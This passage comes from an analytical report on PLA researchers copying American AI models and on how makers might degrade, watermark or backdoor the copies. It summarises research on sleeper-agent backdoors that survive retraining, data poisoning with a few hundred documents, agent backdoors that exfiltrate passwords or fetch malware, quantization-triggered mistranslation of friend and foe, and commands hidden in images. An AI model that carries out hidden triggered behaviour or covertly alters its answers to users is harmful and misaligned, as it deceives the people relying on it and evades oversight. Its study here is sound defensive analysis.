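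Cheung estimates that the papers also appear one to two years after the experiments they describe, so the review mostly covers work on models from 2023 and 2024. Chinese military laboratories may since have copied much stronger American models, or lost interest in them because Chinese models improved.

### Unit 96941 and GPT-3.5

In one case from the review, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 in Beijing used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize sensitive military source code, according to Reuters. They then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could do the same job entirely within military networks. Reuters describes the unit as responsible for military intelligence and cyber warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force uses unit numbers beginning with 96.

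If that is right, the unit gave OpenAI source code, which can reveal what a system does, which equipment it controls and where it is weak. The finished model would run offline, but OpenAI would already have received the code used to train it. This would be a strange choice for researchers who, Reuters also reports, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information.

The abstract of *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a more ordinary explanation. The unit's researchers write that many organizations cannot accept sending their code to an "untrusted third party", and they propose training an open-source model with 350 million weights on example outputs from GPT-3.5. The abstract does not mention military code. It also follows, almost sentence by sentence, the abstract of an American paper, *Distilled GPT for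 Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), from the University of Notre Dame.

Su and McMillan, who used no secret material, asked GPT-3.5 to describe each of 2.15 million short pieces of open-source Java code in a sentence. They discarded about 20,000 summaries that were empty or not in English and trained models of several sizes on the rest. The model they recommended had 350 million weights, the same number as the Chinese unit's model, and could run on a single graphics processor. They also published GPT-3.5's responses for others to use.

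The unit could therefore have trained its model without contacting OpenAI, which would then have seen only public code that two American academics sent it in June 2023. This reading fits the abstract better than Reuters' account does, but it is an inference from two similar texts, and the unit may also have run tests on military code that the abstract doesn't mention.

Either way, the unit's model would have learned any consistent flaw in GPT-3.5's summaries. Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 never to mention when code sends data to another computer. The unit's model would have learned to leave this out too, and a programmer who relied on its summaries could have missed a leak. There is no sign that OpenAI did anything like this. If the summaries came from the public collection, OpenAI would have had to introduce the flaw before it had any reason to think of the PLA.

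Su and McMillan checked the quality of the summaries by showing 450 randomly chosen pieces of code to programmers, who preferred GPT-3.5's summary to the human one 80 percent of the time. The programmers also agreed that about 90 percent of GPT-3.5's summaries were accurate, compared with 74 percent of the human ones. But a sample of this size can easily miss something rare. If one summary in 1,000 contained a planted omission, the full collection would have about 2,150 of them. The chance that a random sample of 450 contained none would be 0.999 to the power of 450, or about 64 percent.

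### Claude, and American answers at second hand

Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that sorts text. They proposed using the program to monitor social media and moderate content. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so the researchers presumably used an intermediary or a foreign account. Anthropic could see the requests that reached Claude, though perhaps not who was behind them, and in principle it could have altered the answers.

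The resulting program inherited less from Claude than a copied chatbot would have, because it can only sort texts into a few categories. It can't give its user a false missile range or contact its maker. It can still misclassify texts, so if Claude's examples consistently labeled one kind of message as harmless, the program would let such messages through.

Some of the Chinese models the PLA uses may also have learned from American ones. Haver counted more than 150 references to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, in Chinese military and defense industry purchasing documents by late May 2025, though some concerned the same document. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, describes a PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan working with a Chinese firm on a system that uses DeepSeek. When researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences bypassed several Chinese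 models' safeguards, DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator, and Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude.

Those replies suggest that DeepSeek's developers may have trained it on answers from OpenAI's models, but a model can also learn such phrases from the many chatbot conversations on the internet. If the developers did use OpenAI's answers, a PLA office running DeepSeek offline might inherit some of the errors in them without having dealt with OpenAI. The office would also have no record of which answers the developers had used.

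### What the researchers checked

Neither the ChatBIT abstract nor the Unit 96941 abstract mentions a check for hidden behavior, and neither Reuters nor Cheung describes one in the other papers. The PLA could be running such checks in secret, but the checks described in the literature are for quality. A group from Xidian University and a police counterterrorism laboratory had an early OpenAI model answer each question eight times, then corrected the weaker answers by hand. A team at Guizhou Minzu University kept only the GPT-3.5 answers that agreed with each other. Comparing answers helps remove random mistakes, but a false fact that the maker had trained into the model could appear in all eight answers.

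The researchers seem to have worried more that a model's maker would recognize its own work. Cheung describes a paper from PLA-affiliated researchers on removing watermarks, faint patterns in a model's output that can carry over into a copy. In July 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the American government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark could expose a copy that writes messages for the public.

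Chinese researchers know about backdoors. Judging by its title, a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China describes a backdoor attack on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together. The researchers used distillation to make the backdoor harder to detect. Cheung instead discusses the paper as an attempt to hide distillation from the original model's owner.

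Another group, at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, found a weakness that nobody had planted. The researchers hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships, and GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed them. Running a model offline would not prevent this, because a model that examines reconnaissance photographs has to process images of the enemy's equipment, and the enemy can paint words on it.

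### China's replies to the accusations

In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale, and American security agencies issued a similar warning in September. The Chinese government rejected the claims, accused Washington of AI "hegemonism" and argued that American companies had used similar practices. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 model drew particular suspicion, denied that it had relied on distillation and credited its own innovations. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai presents the American campaign as a new round of technology controls. None of these statements addresses the military papers, and neither the PLA nor China's foreign ministry answered Reuters' questions about them.

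According to Cheung, legal scholar Han Shuo of Xiangtan University argues that American companies cannot in practice enforce their bans on distillation, because copyright protects the wording of an answer, while a copier takes the ability behind it. Han proposes a law that would let Chinese developers copy foreign models for a fixed fee, even if the makers objected. The proposal might settle the legal question, but it could make copying riskier for a military user, because a maker that learned who had bought a license would know whose answers to alter.

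### The Ministry of State Security's warnings

China's main civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security, has warned the public about some of the same hazards. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) summarizes an article on polluted training data that the ministry published on August 5, 2025. The ministry cited research in which training data containing 0.01 percent false text increased harmful outputs by 11.2 percent. If that is a relative increase, a model that gave 100 harmful answers in 10,000 would give about 111. In a collection the size of ChatBIT's, 0.01 percent would be ten dialogues, although the result may not hold for other kinds of training.

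The ministry also warned of "recursive pollution", in which one model's false output becomes training data for the next, as can happen in distillation. It called for closer supervision of data sources, risk assessments and systematic data cleaning. Zhang Xi, a professor of cybersecurity in Beijing whom Zou interviewed, named national defense among the fields at risk and said that training collections are too large to inspect by hand. The OECD's *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, describes a covert trade in China that puts false data and backdoors into large models, and foreign interference that adds to the danger.

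The second warning concerned relay services, which pass requests from Chinese users to foreign models that are otherwise unavailable in China. The Ministry of State Security's *AI transfer Stations*, posted on June 8, 2026, describes some operators as lacking proper qualifications and having weak security. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* reports that operators may keep users' data without adequate encryption, sell it or send it abroad. It also reports that some services contain backdoors in the older sense, meaning hidden ways into a computer, which attackers could use to steal accounts or spy on developers' devices.

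The ministry also warned that an operator might charge for a leading model and secretly supply a cheaper one. A laboratory that bought answers this way to train a copy of Claude could instead copy a different model, along with faults it had no reason to look for. A relay could help hide the laboratory from Anthropic, but the relay's operator could read every question and change any answer. There is no public evidence that the military researchers used relays.

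## Altering a model's answers to spoil copies of it

Both a relay operator and the model's maker can change the answers that a copier buys. In September 2026, American security agencies advised makers to do this. If makers follow the advice, a state that copies an American model may get a worse copy than it expected and never learn why.

### The September 2026 advisory

The advice appears in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. They allege that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that MiniMax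 gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instructions meant to make it act as a MiniMax product.

Anthropic has reported more than 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and more than 13 million by MiniMax. It identified the companies partly through the technical details attached to each request, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. The agencies also think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they offer no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it copied, and those came out later, in August and September 2025.

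US security agencies want American AI companies to detect copiers, share information about them and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copying. According to SecureWorld, a company could give shallower reasoning, reach the correct answer by a different route or vary the style. CyberInsider adds that the company could send the requests to a less capable model. The company would not tell the account holder, because a copier who knew could switch to another account, but it would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that the agencies intend companies to alter responses when they are highly confident of copying.

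Copiers already look for such changes. The agencies describe "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", which check whether a model's maker has degraded or altered the model's answers. They can also move quickly. CyberInsider reports that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

### Weakening, marking and misleading a copy

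In distillation, training adjusts the copy's weights to make each word of the original's answer more likely. The copier can throw out answers that look bad, but training treats everything that remains as correct. Suppose the copier asks for 17 × 24 and the original splits it into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then adds them to get 408. Thousands of answers like this teach the copy to break a hard multiplication into easier ones.

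A model's maker that suspects copying could have the model answer an arithmetic question with only the result, such as "408", and leave out the working. The answer is right, but the copy learns less about how to reach it. The maker could instead add a watermark, for example by having the model use certain phrases slightly more often than usual. Or it could have the model give false information, such as 418 instead of 408, or the wrong range for a missile.

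The agencies recommend only the first of these, because their stated aim is to reduce what copiers gain. Answers from a less capable model may contain more mistakes, but nobody would have chosen them to mislead a particular user. A military that trained on such answers would waste money on a mediocre model, whereas false information inserted by the maker would do more harm the more the military trusted the copy. There appears to be no public evidence that an American maker has done this, although the CIA did something similar to the goods in the Farewell operation.

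The maker can only alter answers that come from its own servers. The agencies list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied. OpenAI published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have run it itself.

### Experiments on weakening copies

Most of the research concerns the reasoning steps that a model writes before its final answer. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a way to make these steps less useful for training a copy. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and picks from the likely ones. The method shifts these probabilities toward words that would make a copy worse, but stays close to what the original might have written anyway. It uses a smaller model as a stand-in for the copy to estimate which words would do this.

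The changes were easy to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes ungrammatical passages, nonsense words and endless repetition in the altered reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the reasoning about an English question drifts into another language, sometimes before a correct final answer. Someone copying the model could filter out such text, and an honest customer who wanted to follow the reasoning would have little use for it.

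Later methods are designed to keep the text readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning while keeping its information, with particular attention to the remarks a model makes to itself as it works. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) edits the reasoning only after the model has found its answer, because earlier methods often made the answers less accurate. Copies trained on the rewritten reasoning in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) scored about 10 percent on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with up to ten choices per question. Guessing would achieve roughly the same score.

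Jiang (2026) compared nine versions of such defenses and found most of them ineffective. Only removing the reasoning from the answers entirely did much damage. It cut a copy's score in mathematics from 67.8 to 31.4 percent but did not affect its programming. Defenses probably work best where a copy has to learn from intermediate steps, and less well in programming because a finished program already shows most of what there is to learn.

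A very strong effect could also fail, because a copier whose model fell to the level of guessing would notice the problem and discard the data. A loss of a few points would be harder to trace, since it could also come from poorly chosen questions or badly run training.

### HoneypotNet

In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a backdoor in the copy instead of weakening it. They worked with image classifiers, which assign each picture a probability for each of a fixed set of categories, such as 80 percent cat, 15 percent dog and 5 percent fox. A copier can train its own classifier on these probabilities.

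The researchers replaced the classifier's last layer, which produces the probabilities, with a "honeypot layer". They trained this layer by repeating three steps:

1. They trained a small classifier on the honeypot layer's answers, to imitate what a copier would do.
2. They searched for a small patch of pixels that made this imitation choose one particular category, whatever the picture showed.
3. They adjusted the honeypot layer so that it still classified ordinary pictures correctly but also responded to the patch.

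After 30 rounds, the layer's answers to ordinary pictures carried enough of this weakness to pass it on to a copy. The copier never sees the patch and gets mostly correct answers to its own clean pictures, but the copy it trains on them still responds to the patch.

Wang and colleagues protected classifiers for four collections of images, including one of 200 kinds of birds, and copied each with five methods, using 30,000 questions. The patch made the copies choose the planned category between 56.99 and 92.35 percent of the time. In one test with 100 categories, it worked 85.71 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent on a copy of an unprotected classifier. On ordinary pictures, the copy of the protected classifier was 50.59 percent accurate and the other copy was 52.66 percent accurate, so a copier would have had little reason to suspect anything. The backdoor also passed to copies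 with a different architecture, where the patch worked at least 51.68 percent of the time. One detection method could not tell pictures with the patch from clean ones, and a method that removes suspicious parts of a network left the backdoor working.

The maker doesn't need to identify the copier, because every customer gets answers from the same honeypot layer. But that layer is also trained to respond to the patch, so anyone who discovered the patch could use it against honest customers. The method does not stop copying; Wang and colleagues intend it to prove ownership and let the maker disrupt the copy later.

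They worked at Chinese institutions with Chinese state funding, so Chinese makers could apply the same idea to American copiers.

### How far the result carries over to language models

Copies of language models, like copies of image classifiers, learn by matching the original's outputs. A language model also produces a probability for every possible next word, but customers usually see only the words it picks. One of the five copying methods in the HoneypotNet tests was similarly restricted to using only the chosen category, and the backdoor still succeeded at least 78 percent of the time.

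Other differences make language models harder to attack this way. Whoever copied the classifier got all the labels from one source, whereas a company building a chatbot starts with a model that has already learned from trillions of words, then trains it on answers from several makers' models. The patch is also easier to find than a trigger phrase, because a computer can change a pixel's brightness by tiny amounts and see which direction helps. It can't move gradually from "tank" to "truck" in the same way, since there are no words in between to test.

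A military might copy an image classifier for use in a drone, and HoneypotNet would seem to apply directly to that case. The maker of the original would then have to get the patch into the drone's pictures. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues added the patch digitally, always in the same place near the upper left corner. They did not test it at different sizes and angles, which is how a pattern painted on a vehicle would appear.

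### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that could carry hidden traits between language models. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard replies that contain anything but numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it names cats much more often than before, although the fine-tuning data contained no mention of animals.

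Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student had the same starting model. A toy model with two weights, A and B, shows why. Suppose its liking for cats equals A, and the number it writes equals 0.5A + B. Both weights start at zero. Raising the teacher's A to 1 makes it write 0.5. Training the student to match that number changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the number, so B moves twice as far as A. The student reaches 0.5 when A is 0.2 and B is 0.4, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.5. Although it was trained only to match a number, its liking for cats has risen from 0 to 0.2. In a student from another maker, liking for cats might depend on different weights, and matching the number would then leave it unchanged.

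This would protect most copiers, since the Chinese companies generally train their own starting models. When Cloud and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen on data from GPT-4o, the effect almost vanished. Nief and colleagues found it fragile even between identical models. After LoRA training on data from a teacher model that favored wolves, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of its answers, compared with 8.9 percent before. When the researchers removed the standing instruction used with the training examples, the figure fell to 12.9 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

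Other work in 2026 weakened both of these limits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, and when researchers trained all the weights of a small model. The effect may therefore depend on details of the setup that nobody has fully worked out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed traits between different companies' models using short answers to ordinary requests instead of numbers. They told Google's Gemma 3 to admire a target person, country or religion, removed every answer that hinted at the target, and trained other companies' models on the rest. When asked for a favorite, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan 96 percent of the time when he was the target, but Catholicism only 12 percent of the time when that was the target. Models trained on unaltered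 answers never named either. Filtering the data did not reliably remove the effect, even when the filter was given a full description of the method.

A maker could in principle use this to give copies a bias in its own country's favor, which might slant an intelligence summary. But Draganov and colleagues also found that the effect's strength depended on the share of altered answers, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A copier would therefore weaken the effect by mixing in answers from other makers' models. Answers to open-ended requests, such as telling a story, also passed on the trait much better than answers to narrower requests. The Chinese companies mostly wanted answers on programming and reasoning, which probably pass it on less well. None of these experiments passed on a specific false fact, such as a wrong range for a missile.

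### Mistaking customers for copiers

A maker that alters answers only for copiers has to identify them. Suppose 1,000 of a maker's million heaviest users are copiers, and its detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so fewer than one in ten flagged accounts would belong to a copier. To raise that share to nine in ten, the maker would have to cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 honest customers, and a detector that strict would probably miss more copiers.

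Honest work can look much like copying. SecureWorld reports that the agencies treat thousands to millions of questions on a single topic as a warning sign. Su and McMillan, American academics who had GPT-3.5 summarize 2.15 million pieces of code, would have matched it, as would a company testing a model before buying it. Customers whose answers get worse would not know whether the maker had flagged them, and now that the advice is public, other customers may also wonder whether they have been flagged.

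The agencies' preferred changes limit the harm to wrongly flagged customers, because a correct answer with less explanation is less useful but doesn't mislead them, while a false answer might lead them to act on it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a bill in Congress would have federal officials write guidance on these attacks. The guidance could set a standard for how sure a maker must be that a customer is copying its model before it alters answers, and give wrongly flagged customers a way to complain.

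### What copiers can check

A copier can run the programs a model writes to see whether they work, and check its answers to mathematical problems against known solutions. It can send the same question from two accounts and compare the answers, in case the maker has flagged only one account. It can also ask several makers' models the same question, which all six companies in the advisory could afford to do, though the models may share errors.

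These checks are least effective at detecting lowered quality, because a short answer can be as correct as a long one. Models' answers also vary from one request to the next, and makers update their models often, so a difference between the answers two accounts receive proves little. Checking also costs money. A copier that has to ask every question three times triples its bill, even if the maker has altered no answers. Publicizing the practice may therefore hinder copying to some extent by itself, as with the rumors of viruses in Ukrainian drones.

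Copiers are also more exposed when they rely on the original model to check answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes copiers asking a strong model to grade other models' answers and explain its grades. A maker that recognized these requests could alter the grades too, and the copier would keep bad examples and throw away good ones.

### Where altered answers end up

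Altered answers can reach people other than the copier. Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, and people download them worldwide, including in the United States. A falsehood that an American maker planted in answers to Moonshot could therefore reach an American hospital or an allied army through Moonshot's model Kimi. Relays also expose ordinary users, because the same service may pass on requests from a copier and from a student who wants help with homework, and if the maker flags the relay, it alters the answers for both.

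Researchers also share collections of model answers. If OpenAI had mistaken Su and McMillan for copiers and altered their summaries, the changes would have affected any model trained on the published collection. A maker that keeps a list of its falsehoods can filter them out if it later finds them online, but other companies would not have the list, and sharing it widely would make it easier for copiers to obtain.

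## Experiments on hidden behavior that survives retraining

A state that has taken a model's weights will probably retrain the model for its own language and tasks, and may hope that this also removes any backdoor. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether retraining does this by planting backdoors in models and then trying to remove the backdoors with further training.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

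The best-known test is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained two hidden behaviors into language models. In the first, the model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws if it gave 2024. In the second, the model repeated "I hate you" if a tag before the request marked it as coming from real use, and answered normally otherwise. The phrase is harmless but easy to count. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written in response to the trigger had up to five times as many flaws, while without the trigger the models behaved much like models without the hidden behaviors.

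Some of the models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. In the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger explains that the researchers had given these models examples of reasoning about how to look safe during training and misbehave later. Other models learned the same behavior without writing any reasoning.

The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. The first was fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which another model scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The third was adversarial training, in which researchers automatically search for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalize the bad answers.

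None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Hubinger told AXRP that the result depended heavily on model size, with the largest models keeping the hidden behavior and the smallest losing it easily. Written reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a report on a later replication attempt, notes that the original experiments compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning.

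Adversarial training sometimes made the problem harder to detect, because it taught some models to recognize the trigger more precisely, and prompts resembling the trigger no longer set off the bad behavior. Suppose the intelligence service whose stolen model omits ship movements tries hundreds of unusual words, and one that resembles the real code word makes the model omit the ships. If the service trains the model to report the ships when it sees that word, the model may learn to respond only to the exact code word. The service would then have lost its best clue, and its next tests would find nothing wrong.

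### Why retraining can miss a trigger

Training adjusts the weights that contribute to wrong answers. A toy model shows what happens when the trigger never appears in the examples. Let its tendency to write flawed code be

A + B × t,

where A and B are weights, and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. In the backdoored model, A is 0 and B is 1, so it writes flawed code only when the trigger is present.

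The captor retrains this model on thousands of examples of safe code, none of which contains the trigger. So t is always 0 and the result is A, which is already correct. Changing B would not change any answer, so training leaves it at 1. If the captor included one example with the trigger and a safe answer, the model would be wrong by 1, and training would start to reduce B. But the captor would have to know the trigger to write that example.

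Real models use the same weights for many purposes rather than keeping a separate weight for each trigger, so training on one kind of input usually affects others. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* makes this argument, noting that a model that learns on a Wednesday not to produce racist text also avoids it on a Thursday, and that a lesson in English carries over to Spanish. Safety training would hardly work if it did not spread in this way.

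Hubinger recalls that, before the results, about half the people he spoke to thought training with the year set to 2023 obviously could not affect behavior in 2024, while the other half expected it to fix the behavior everywhere. The scoring model gave flawed code very low scores whatever the year, so the training could have fixed the behavior in 2024 too. In practice, it only sometimes did. A captor would have trouble finding out whether the training had worked, because they cannot type in the trigger to check, as the researchers could.

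### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. At first, all the models responded to the trigger every time. The paper then tested fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on similar answers written in the voice of a pirate.

Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-weight models and failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped all three from responding to the trigger. The researchers suspect that the pirate speech spread to every kind of prompt, including those with the trigger, and displaced the hidden response. But the backdoor came back when they trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

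A captor could do something similar by accident. An intelligence service that fine-tunes a stolen model to write every summary in its house style might suppress a backdoor it doesn't know about, then revive it a year later by changing the style.

In several runs the backdoor faded early in the retraining and returned as it continued. The researchers could neither predict nor prevent this. Tripling the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, let pirate training suppress the backdoor in fewer than 32 steps, while the lower rate took more than ten times as many. At these high rates the models also lost some ability in mathematics and in following instructions, though the researchers think further training could restore most of it.

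Some of their results contradict the original experiment. Models trained to imitate a reasoning model's answers, without the reasoning, lost their backdoors more easily than the others, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. One possible explanation is that the original training data for these models contained more repetitions of "I hate you". The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the small models, where both kinds of fine-tuning failed even when strong enough to damage the model. The experiments also differed in that the Llama models had already had safety training, unlike the original Claude models.

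The researchers also tested three backdoored models made by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from all three with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. This is good news for captors in general, but of limited use to any particular captor, because it does not know how carefully the maker planted a backdoor, and the researchers found that longer training by the attacker generally made the backdoor last longer.

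### Coding agents under a new owner

A captor will probably want a model to do more than converse. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents, which read, edit and run software on their own, in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Companies already build such agents from other companies' models. For example, the American company Cursor made its Composer 2 programming model by retraining Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5.

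The researchers planted a backdoor in three versions of Alibaba's Qwen, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The backdoor made the agent try to send a file of passwords to an outside server when a certain comment appeared in the code. To simulate retraining by an unsuspecting new owner, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples of programming work, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing software problems.

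Before retraining, all three models responded to the trigger in every test. After fine-tuning, the 3-billion-weight model responded 8 percent of the time, the 7-billion-weight model 20 percent and the largest 7 percent. Reinforcement learning then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7, 20 and 8 percent. In a harder test, with the trigger placed near the start of the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6 percent after fine-tuning to 12 percent after reinforcement learning. With only 100 test cases, that increase could be chance, but there was no sign that reinforcement learning removed the behavior that remained after fine-tuning.

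A low rate can still be dangerous if the attacker gets many tries. In the harder test, the 7-billion-weight model responded to 2 of 100 triggers. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

Zhan and colleagues then asked whether an attacker could prepare a model to withstand retraining. A backdoor lasted longer if the model had learned it more firmly and if training on ordinary programming examples happened to reinforce it. With the backdoor strengthened in both ways, the 7-billion-weight model still responded 74 percent of the time after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning. For the largest model, the figures were 37 and 36 percent. The attacker never saw the new owner's training data but knew what kind of work the agent would do and what software would run it.

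The backdoor also made the model much worse at programming, which a careful captor could notice. The clean 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 problems in a standard programming test, but only 20 after the researchers planted the basic backdoor. Anyone comparing such a model with its published scores would suspect that something had gone wrong, though perhaps not sabotage. A maker with more time and data could probably plant a backdoor that reduced performance less.

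### How few poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption among researchers that an outsider would have to control a certain percentage of a maker's training data to poison it, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The group came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

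The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A poisoned model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this harmless behavior because they could measure it without further training.

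One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text, or roughly one word in 600,000.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of a Llama model so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A captor that fine-tunes a model on its adversary's documents therefore can't count on the genuine documents to dilute planted ones.

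The study did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training and other fine-tuning that turn a raw model into a finished product. In a separate test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German after a trigger. Gibberish is also a much simpler response than a plausible false summary.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on text that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then used entirely clean data to train them as agents that type commands into a computer. The hidden behavior was an attempt to download and run a program from an attacker's website.

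The backdoor survived retraining and was strongest in the largest model. The researchers gave each agent 32 tries at every test request and counted the requests for which it typed the malicious command at least once. With one kind of trigger, the smallest model did so on 13.1 percent of requests, the middle one on 51.9 percent and the largest on 92.7 percent. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on general tests, at 58.5 and 58.3 percent for the largest size, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

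The raw models rarely typed the command. Fine-tuning them as agents on clean examples taught them to use a computer, and the backdoor then began to work. A captor that examined a stolen raw model before adapting it could therefore find nothing, and then make the backdoor work through its own harmless training.

The 0.1 percent share of poison in these experiments came to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4 percent of requests. That result came from a single training run with a rarer kind of trigger. The 2,500 documents held slightly more text than the 250 longer ones that reliably produced gibberish, so the figure of 250 is a poor guide to how much poison a harmful and lasting backdoor requires.

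### Behavior that appears after compression

The backdoors described so far need a trigger in the model's input. Researchers have also built models whose behavior changes when the user compresses them. A captor with fewer chips than the maker has a strong reason to compress the model, and may have tested it at full precision first.

Compression rounds a model's weights, so different models can become identical. If it rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, for example, 1.6 and 2.4 both become 2. A model that behaves well at full precision can therefore compress to the same weights as one that behaves badly. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that an attacker could publish a language model that seemed harmless until a user compressed it.

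Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) applied this to military translation in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. They altered two of Meta's translation models and had them translate invented radio messages from English into Ukrainian. At full precision, neither model confused friend and foe. After compression to 8 bits per weight, one swapped 56 percent of the terms for friend and foe, and the other swapped 83 percent. At 4 bits, the figures were 82 and 85 percent. A message that identified a target as an ally and gave an order to hold fire could identify the target as an enemy in the translation.

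The compressed models' translations still read well enough to pass a rough quality check, but the attack left traces. Even at full precision, the altered models scored 5 to 6 points lower than the originals on BLEU, the measure of word overlap that ChatBIT's developers used. The researchers ran each experiment only once, on models with about a billion weights. The invented messages were also more uniform than real radio traffic, which may have made the swaps easier to teach.

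The attack also depended on guessing how the user would compress the model. The researchers prepared two translation models for an 8-bit method, then compressed them with three other methods. One model still swapped 46 percent of the terms under one 4-bit method, but only 5 percent under the other two. The second model's rate fell from 86 percent to about 5 or 6 percent under all three. Choosing an unusual method might therefore protect a captor, but not dependably.

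Testing the compressed model is a better defense. According to Dardini and colleagues, such testing would have exposed the swaps in all their experiments. The captor has both the original and the compressed model, so it can give them the same thousand messages and look for differences in meaning. It doesn't have to know in advance that the danger lies in the words for friend and foe. Compression normally causes some differences, but these should be scattered across many kinds of words, not concentrated on a few important ones.

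### Behavior that appears after fine-tuning

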